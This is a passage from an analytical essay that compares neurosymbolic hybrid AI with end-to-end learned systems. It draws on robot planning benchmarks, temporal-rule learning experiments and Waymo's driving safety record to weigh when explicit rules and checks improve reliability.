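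The task favoured the planner in some ways. Towers of Hanoi is a textbook planning problem, with a few exact rules and few possible states. It was also among the test tasks in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the hybrid's method. The hybrid's demonstrations came with human labels showing how one arrangement of blocks could lead to another, whereas π0 received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". But π0 had six times as many demonstrations, and they included the three-block game the researchers tested it on.

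Planning may explain little of the gap between π0 and the hybrid on three blocks. The game takes seven moves, so if each move succeeded independently at the single-move rate, π0 would finish 38 per cent of its games (0.87⁷) and the hybrid 93 per cent (0.99⁷). They actually finished 34 and 95 per cent. π0's failures weren't really independent, since most came early in the game, but Duggan and colleagues also conclude that it failed mainly because its movements were imprecise. It often retried a missed grasp and missed again. Further training could plausibly fix this without a planner, as it did on LIBERO.

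The four-block game shows a clearer advantage for planning. The correct first move puts the top block in the middle, but π0 tended to put it on the right, as in the three-block game. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reads the study as evidence that vision-language-action models fail as such puzzles get larger. The four-block result supports this reading, at least for a model trained only on three-block games.

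But a planner helps little if the robot can't carry out the plan. π0 with a planner always received a correct plan and still did worse than π0 alone. Duggan and colleagues suggest that training on many different commands may have made its movements less precise.

They also tested whether general-purpose models could write the plan. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 42 of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the other eight, while two small open models never produced a valid plan. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

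### Other robot comparisons from 2026

Several other studies favour hybrids. *SkipVLA* (2026) uses classical planning for some of the steps that a vision-language-action model would otherwise control. On a real robot, with 20 trials for each of three pick-and-place tasks, this improved the success rate of two models. It also cut the energy used in successful trials by an average of 29 per cent for one model and 52 per cent for the other.

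*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) uses a vision-language model to recognise facts about a scene and then searches for a plan symbolically. On tasks including block stacking, the Towers of Hanoi and a simulated kitchen, this worked far better than asking such a model for the plan directly. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did household tasks in a similar way and outperformed larger models that chose actions directly from images. The planner allowed only actions whose preconditions held, so the model didn't have to work out the preconditions at every step.

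*NS-VLA* (2026) splits an instruction into simple steps, such as picking up one object, and a learned controller carries them out. Dividing the task can also help with learning. A robot trained by trial and error learns nothing if it is rewarded only for finishing the whole task and never finishes it. One undivided model failed in all 640 practice runs, while the divided system succeeded in 195. The end-to-end robot that reached 97.6 per cent on long tasks started at 17.3 per cent, so it had some successes to learn from.

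These comparisons are good evidence for planners when a task has clear steps and known rules. They are less informative about tasks such as folding laundry, where the relevant facts are hard to list and most of the difficulty lies in the movement. Learned competitors can also become outdated quickly, as the robot that reached 99.0 per cent on LIBERO shows.

### Exact rules and learned replacements

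In *LTLZinc*, Lorello, Manginas and colleagues (2025) replaced the parts of a hybrid system one at a time. Each version had to decide whether a sequence of images followed a temporal rule. First, a network identified the digits or clothes in the images. A second stage checked relations between them, such as whether three items were of the same kind. A third tracked the state of an automaton representing the rule, and the automaton's final state gave the answer. The second and third stages could each use explicit rules or a small trained network.

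The table shows the percentage of sequences classified correctly, with 10 to 20 steps per sequence. Guessing would get about 50.

| Images and rule | Explicit relations, exact automaton | Explicit relations, learned tracking | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes: one relation holds exactly when another holds two steps later | 50 | 92 | 91 |
| Clothes: three steps with one relation require another at the next | 71 | 88 | 88 |
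| Digits: one relation holds until another is about to | 95 | 45 | 45 |
| Digits and clothes: same rule | 90 | 52 | 47 |
| Digits: an equation holds at every other step | 60 | 98 | 80 |
| Digits: two equations alternate | 52 | 83 | 73 |

No design performed best on every task. On the first task, the exact automaton did no better than guessing, probably because misreadings added up, as they did in the event-detection studies. The second stage judged each relation correctly 92 per cent of the time, so if errors are independent, it would get all 30 judgements in a 15-step sequence right about 8 per cent of the time. On the every-other-step task, training itself seems to have failed, because in some runs the first network never learned to read the digits.

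The two "until" tasks had the opposite result, where the exact automaton was right at least 90 per cent of the time and the learned trackers were close to guessing. Each design generally succeeded and failed on the same tasks when the sequences were 50 to 100 steps long.

Each test set had only 40 sequences, and the researchers left out training runs that diverged. The fully learned version had the same stages as the others, and labels for each stage, so it wasn't an end-to-end agent. The benchmark therefore shows how well individual rules can be replaced by trained networks, but not how an unrestricted network would perform.

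A separate experiment used rules to decide what a network should remember during training. The network learned digits in ten batches, and only one contained zeros. With the usual methods against forgetting, it could no longer recognise any zeros by the end. It recognised 89 per cent of them when the researchers divided its stored images by the states of an automaton describing the order of the batches. In a harder version with 100 kinds of object, such methods made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

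In December 2025, Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues applied the same pipeline to the kind of rules engineers use for dangerous equipment (*Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems*). They used pictures of city sounds in place of the equipment's signals. They trained the systems on 800 sequences of 10 to 25 steps, with labels for every stage.

| Rule | Hybrid | All stages learned |
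|---|---|---|
| After one event, another never happens again | 63% | 50% |
| Every event eventually gets a response | 71% | 59% |
| Between two given events, every request gets a response | 52% | 50% |

Guessing would again be right 50 per cent of the time. Both versions recognised about 80 per cent of the sounds. The researchers think the hybrid made errors because the stage that tracks the automaton's state overfitted, adapting too closely to the training sequences. Misread sounds probably contributed, since each step contained three. As in the CAVIAR video test, being given the rule helped when data were scarce, but none of these systems is fit to monitor dangerous equipment.

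### What driverless cars can tell us

Waymo's cars provide much more evidence than any of these experiments, and their design combines both approaches. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large model that combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. A vision-language model helps with unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. Engineers can train the whole model end to end because its parts exchange learned lists of numbers. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which other software can check. This design largely avoids the problem of discarded information because the explicit symbols supplement the learned signals instead of replacing them.

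A separate component checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if the path breaks one or risks a collision. It works much like a shield, but Waymo describes it as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning, so the check is partly learned. In these accounts, Waymo doesn't give a formal guarantee for it or say how often it intervenes.

Waymo's latest safety figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They compare its cars with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

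| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three such crashes, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 7.8/271.3, or about 0.03 per million miles, which is about a seventh of the human rate.

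Waymo analyses its own record, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have passed peer review. The injury comparison depends on an estimate that about a third of human injury crashes go unreported. The human figures leave out motorways, and analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. Within those limits, the record is strong evidence that the system as a whole is safer than the average human driver.

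The figures don't show how much the learned driver and the checks each contribute. If the learned driver alone would have had six serious crashes over this distance, the checks prevented three. If it would have had 40, they prevented 37. Both cases fit the published total. The maps, the extra sensors and the choice of where to operate also contribute.

Waymo could separate them by publishing how often the checks intervene and using simulation to estimate what would have happened otherwise. A trial on real roads would be dangerous and might not settle the question. Even if each version drove 271 million miles, the difference between three serious crashes and six could easily be due to chance.

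Waymo says the checks are necessary. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). This deserves some weight because Waymo has tried such systems, but the company gave no crash rates for them, and it competes with Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which rely on end-to-end networks. Comparing Waymo's crash record with Tesla's wouldn't isolate the effect of the checks, since Tesla also differs from Waymo in using cameras without lidar.

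### What counts as a hybrid?

In many agents, a language model now writes a program, runs it and acts on the result. The program consists of explicit rules, but no person wrote them, so these agents fall between hybrid and end-to-end designs. Marcus describes hybrids broadly, as systems where neural networks recognise patterns and classical AI techniques help with planning and reasoning. A language model that calls a planner clearly fits this description, and one that writes and runs code arguably does too.

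Wickramarachchi and colleagues set a stricter condition for their own design. A language model may write the robot's plan as code if another component checks the plan against explicit constraints before the robot moves. Running the code is not enough, because if the model writes a program that puts a large block on a small one, the computer will execute it as written. A separate check of the rule about block sizes would reject the program.

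| Agent | Combines a network with symbolic tools | Explicit constraints can stop a plan or action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes and runs code | yes | only with a separate check |
| π0 with planner | yes | no |
| Tufts hybrid | yes | yes, when it plans |
| *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* | yes | yes, when it plans |
| Waymo's cars | yes | yes, but the check is partly learned |

Under the broad definition, hybrids have an impressive record that includes today's coding agents. But coding agents get most of their ability from training large networks, so advocates of end-to-end learning can claim much of the same success. Under the stricter definition, the record is shorter and consists mostly of simulated planning tasks, along with Waymo's cars if a partly learned check qualifies.

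The stricter definition is the relevant one for guarantees, because a rule guarantees nothing about an agent that can ignore it. A coding agent's high success rate is therefore evidence that symbolic tools are useful, but not that the agent will obey a safety rule.
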